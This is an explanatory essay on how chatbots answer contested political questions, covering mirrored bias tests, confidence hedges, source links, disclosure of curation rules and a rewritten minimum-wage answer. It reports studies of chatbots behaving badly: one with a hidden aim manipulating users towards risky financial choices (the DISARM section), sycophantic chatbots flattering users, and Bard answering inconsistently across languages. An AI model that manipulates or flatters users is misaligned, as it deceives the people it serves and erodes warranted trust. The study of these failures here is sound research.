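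Readers also need to know that the chatbot would treat the other side the same way. A developer can test this with mirrored pairs of requests like those of Phan and colleagues. Their training results suggest that models can become more even-handed without becoming less helpful.

Mirrored tests should cover languages too. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), which proposes chatbots that offer several perspectives, describes a study by Urman and Makhortykh of Google's Bard, now called Gemini. Bard declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. A Russian speaker who used only one language would not have seen the difference.

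For the same reason, equal treatment can't make a single answer look more credible. It makes the chatbot more deserving of trust, but users can learn about it only from published tests or outside audits. It also fails if developers demand identical replies when the facts differ, because an honest comparison of two policies may include more criticism of one.

### Marking the doubtful claim

Readers learn more from a hedge on one estimate than from a disclaimer covering the whole answer. Making sure the hedge is accurate is harder, and it matters because readers will follow the hedge even when it is wrong.

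Warren and colleagues tested this with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some participants also saw the chatbot's confidence, shown as a label, a speech bubble or a percentage. Others saw source icons, with or without a sentence suggesting high or low confidence, or nothing extra. Some answers were correct and others incorrect, and the researchers attached high and low confidence to both kinds.

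People who saw a sign of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw a sign of low confidence rated it at 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and incorrect ones 3.62. An arbitrary signal therefore affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, and both effects were small.

Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to trust. On a five-point scale, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was correct and fell by 1.42 if it was incorrect. Trust also fell further on average among people who had seen high confidence, and Warren and colleagues think a confident mistake is especially damaging. If they are right, a chatbot would do better to understate its confidence slightly than to overstate it.

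One interviewee suggested bolding the doubtful parts of an answer and asking readers to check them. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which highlighting uncertain text made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. This evidence comes from AI systems, but none of the three questions was contested. Participants could learn the right dose of a drug at the end of the study. No such answer is available to a student asking about the effect of a minimum wage that nobody has introduced.

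### Letting readers check

Readers have to take a warning on trust unless it comes with an explanation or a source they can judge for themselves. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) compared simple warnings with explanations, using 1,810 Americans and 36 social media posts, half of them misleading. One group saw no fact-checks. On each misleading post, the other groups saw a flag from experts, a flag from ordinary users, or a "community note" in which ordinary users explained what was wrong with the post. The table shows average trust in each type of fact-check, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much more misleading people who saw it rated the misleading posts than the group without fact-checks did.

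| Fact-check | Trust in the fact-check | Increase in judging the post misleading (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag from experts | 0.59 | 7.1 |
| Flag from ordinary users | 0.57 | 6.0 |
| Note from ordinary users, with an explanation | 0.63 | 9.6 |

People trusted ordinary users slightly less than experts when both only flagged a post, so the notes' advantage probably comes from their explanations. Supporters of both Joe Biden and Donald Trump trusted the notes more than the flags. The gain was smallest, at 2.3 points, when Trump supporters read notes on posts that favoured their own side.

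The notes' advantage over flags may be smaller in everyday use, because Drolsbach and colleagues chose real notes that people with differing views had already rated helpful. A chatbot's quick explanation might do worse. The notes also corrected someone else's post, while a chatbot has to explain its own answer. Still, the result supports writing "economists disagree because they compare different places" rather than "this topic is disputed".

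Links to sources seem to help too. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, analysed 41,128 notes on the social network X. The odds that readers rated a note helpful were 2.33 times higher if it linked to a source, and links to highly partisan sources helped less. People who add links may also write better notes, so the link itself may not account for the whole difference.

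The evidence is weaker for AI systems. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, looking at the chatbot's sources was one of the most common ways to check an answer, while asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common. But in their experiment, participants did not trust an answer with source icons significantly more than one with no indicator. They saw only a screenshot, so they couldn't open the sources to check the answer.

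Links don't help when readers don't open them, when the page doesn't exist or when it doesn't support the claim. Interviewees said they had followed links to websites that didn't exist, and one admitted skipping sources when in a hurry. The interviewees preferred a short excerpt beside the claim it supported. The choice of source can also slant an answer. A student given a link only to the Economic Policy Institute's summary will get a very different picture from one given only the review by Neumark and Shirley.

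### Admitting to holding back

If a rule stops a chatbot from recommending a policy, the chatbot can say so, explain why the rule exists and say which part of the answer the rule affects. An explanation can make a refusal more satisfying, though repetition may weaken the benefit. Readers also learn that they need to look elsewhere for a recommendation.

Disclosure can lower trust, and sometimes it should. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built DISARM, an interface that exposes manipulation during a conversation. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden and harmful aim, such as pushing people who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. For about half the participants, DISARM interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then tagged manipulative replies, and users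 could open a tagged reply to see the suspicious phrase, the tactic and the motive behind it.

People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale without DISARM, and 3.3 points with it. People who saw the disclosures also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.51 out of 7, against 5.02) and rated its advice as more biased. Their view of its ethics fell more than their view of its ability.

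Most people still didn't challenge the chatbot's motives. Smith and colleagues sorted the 1,927 messages from people using DISARM and found that 28.4 percent disputed the substance of the advice, 4.6 percent confronted the chatbot about manipulation, and about 40 percent offered no resistance. A user who learns about a rule may therefore want evidence to argue with more than a discussion of the chatbot's motives.

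In early interviews, 12 people rarely used a detailed panel beside the conversation but read the tags under individual replies. A chatbot's notice would probably work best in the same place, next to the question the chatbot isn't fully answering.

DISARM worked partly because it used the chatbot's own plan, which named the tactic behind each reply. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two people who did this for the same 100 replies agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either of them. Outsiders may have similar trouble recognizing curation, so users need the developer to disclose it accurately. A notice is worse than no notice if the model invents the reason for the curation, or if the curation rule also affects parts of the answer described as unaffected.

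The experiment is only a rough guide to what would happen if a company disclosed ordinary caution, such as a rule against recommending a side on the minimum wage. Participants were learning about a chatbot that really was working against them, which is much more alarming. Trust in AI generally fell in both groups by the end, after the researchers had told everyone about the manipulation.

### Should a model give its own view?

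The case for reticence starts with how many people a chatbot reaches. Suppose 10 million people ask a chatbot whether to raise the minimum wage, and it persuades 2 percent of them. One company's training decisions would have moved 200,000 people in the same direction. A newspaper columnist may also persuade readers, but those readers know they are getting one person's opinion and can easily find a columnist who disagrees. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* uses the phrase "manufactured consensus" for the risk that chatbots with a single voice will influence what large numbers of people believe.

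Giving a view could also make a chatbot less convincing about facts. If a chatbot recommended a higher minimum wage, opponents might dismiss its estimates of job losses. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, warnings that a chatbot was biased made people harder to persuade. Applying that result here is an extrapolation, because the participants were warned of the bias and didn't infer it from an opinion the chatbot had volunteered.

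A model's opinion may also depend on who asks, as GPT-5.5's did on abortion in Timoneda's audit. Presenting such an opinion as the model's considered judgement would be misleading.

Critics reply that neutrality is a judgement too. Read the Sequences argues that saying the evidence is evenly balanced is a definite position, which can be as wrong as any other. Its example is a person who tries to look impartial by saying that the evidence doesn't favour natural selection over intelligent design. The essay applies the point to policy as well, arguing that telling both sides of the abortion debate to compromise is a third position rather than a neutral one.

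A second objection, about honesty, is that reticence hides a model's influence without removing it. If a model leans one way, its choice of arguments may reflect that lean even when it gives no verdict. Readers who knew its opinion could allow for this, but a neutral-sounding answer gives them no warning.

The critics have the stronger case on questions of fact. A chatbot that knows the evidence favours one answer should say so. On questions of values, a chatbot can honestly decline to take a side and avoid their main objection. The essay distinguishes between judging that two sides are equal, choosing not to spend effort on a question, and pretending that either choice shows superior wisdom. A chatbot can say "I don't recommend a side on this" without claiming that the sides are equal, a claim it would have to defend if it said "Both sides have equally good points."

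Researchers could test the honesty objection by giving people the same arguments with and without a verdict and comparing how far their opinions move. If people moved almost as far without the verdict, reticence would do little to protect their independence, and stating the view openly would look better. If the verdict caused most of the movement, withholding it would be easier to defend. According to the essay, judges regularly give verdicts without losing their reputation for impartiality, perhaps because everyone understands that ruling is their job. Nobody has given chatbots that job on political questions, but users' expectations could change.

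### Trust that the answers deserve

Some of these methods may lower a chatbot's ratings, since users mind vague answers less than open refusals. Flattery may earn even higher ratings than vagueness. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites research in which sycophantic chatbots, which flatter and agree too readily, endorsed users' beliefs almost 50 percent more than people judging the same situations did, and users gave those chatbots higher trust ratings. A developer that trained only for trust ratings could therefore end up rewarding concealment and flattery.

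Ratings collected before people know whether an answer is good are a particularly poor guide. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people trusted correct answers only 0.08 standard deviations more than incorrect ones before they knew which were correct, and 1.94 more afterward. The first ratings mostly reflected something other than accuracy, such as fluency or a confident tone. On contested questions, users may never get the information that would change their ratings.

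A better target is warranted trust, which rises and falls with how much the answers deserve it. By this standard, the lower trust in the chatbot with DISARM was a success, because that chatbot really was manipulative. A developer could measure warranted trust on factual questions by checking whether people believe correct answers more than incorrect ones. A change that raised belief in both equally would raise average trust without improving warranted trust.

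Questions of value have no correct answer to compare the model's answer with, so the developer could instead tell users afterwards which rule shaped the answer and what it left out, then ask whether they felt misled. An open refusal should leave few users feeling misled, because they already knew that something was missing, but a silent omission that depends on their not knowing would probably leave many feeling that way.

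A company that aims for warranted trust may lose customers to a rival that flatters them, at least until those customers realize they are being flattered. Companies could help users compare them on more than tone by publishing the results of mirrored tests and tests with disclosure afterwards, especially if outsiders ran the tests.

### The minimum-wage answer, rewritten

The student asked, "Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs, and should it be raised?" The starting point is the stock disclaimer: "The minimum wage is a complex and sensitive topic. As an AI, I don't take political positions. Please consult a range of sources."

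Each stage in the table replaces or adds to part of that reply. The middle column, read from top to bottom, gives the finished answer.

| Change | New text | Reason, and whether anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the questions | "You've asked two questions. The first is about evidence, and the second is also about values." | The student can see which disagreement research might settle. Untested. |
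| Give the evidence | "A small rise probably costs few jobs or none, and a large one could cost more. Economists still disagree about the losses, partly because they disagree about which places make a fair comparison." | A conclusion with an explained disagreement is more useful than "complex". Tested in news and fact-checking, but not in chatbots' political answers. |
| Mark the doubtful figure and link to it | "For a $15 federal minimum, the Congressional Budget Office's 2019 estimate was 1.3 million people out of work, with a two-thirds chance that the true figure lay between about zero and 3.7 million." (The link goes here.) | The range shows how uncertain the figure is, and the student can check it. Ranges cost human sources little trust. The benefit of links in chatbots' political answers is untested. |
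| Let the sides reply to each other | "Supporters think higher pay for many workers is worth some lost jobs. Opponents reply that the least skilled may lose most, and that a tax credit could help poor families instead. Supporters answer that taxpayers would then be topping up low wages." | Each side gets a serious argument. Both sides approved of balanced AI answers, but adding replies is untested. |
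| Admit to holding back | "I haven't said whether to raise it. My developer tells me not to recommend a side on political questions, because I talk to so many people. That rule doesn't cover the job estimates." | The student knows what is missing and why. Whether this limits distrust is untested. |
| Offer a next step | "If you tell me how you'd weigh higher pay against lost jobs, I can help you work out what follows." | The student can still reach a decision. An offer to continue made refusals less frustrating in an earlier AI experiment, but this version is untested. |

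The notice comes after the evidence because the student asked about jobs, not about the chatbot. It could still backfire if a student who had never thought about company rules starts wondering what else they affect. Saying that the rule covers only recommendations won't reassure anyone who already distrusts the company, and the chatbot should say it only if it is true.

The finished answer is also much longer than the disclaimer, and some students would prefer two sentences. For them, the chatbot could keep the conclusion about jobs, the range and the notice, and offer to give the arguments on request. Cutting the risk to jobs instead would also shorten the answer and please supporters of a rise, but the chatbot would again be leaving something out without saying so.

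The developer could check whether the model treats both sides equally by changing the question to "Does keeping the minimum wage where it is hurt workers, and should it stay there?" The new answer should add evidence about pay, since the student has asked about it, but the job estimates and the care given to each side should stay the same.

The student may still ask, "Fine, but which is it?" Repeating the notice would sound evasive. The chatbot could instead give conditional answers. It could say that someone who accepts some job losses in return for higher pay for many more workers has a good reason to support a rise, and that someone who thinks nobody should lose a job for that purpose has a good reason to oppose a large one. This follows the rule and still tells the student something new. It is also untested whether students would find this more honest than a second refusal.
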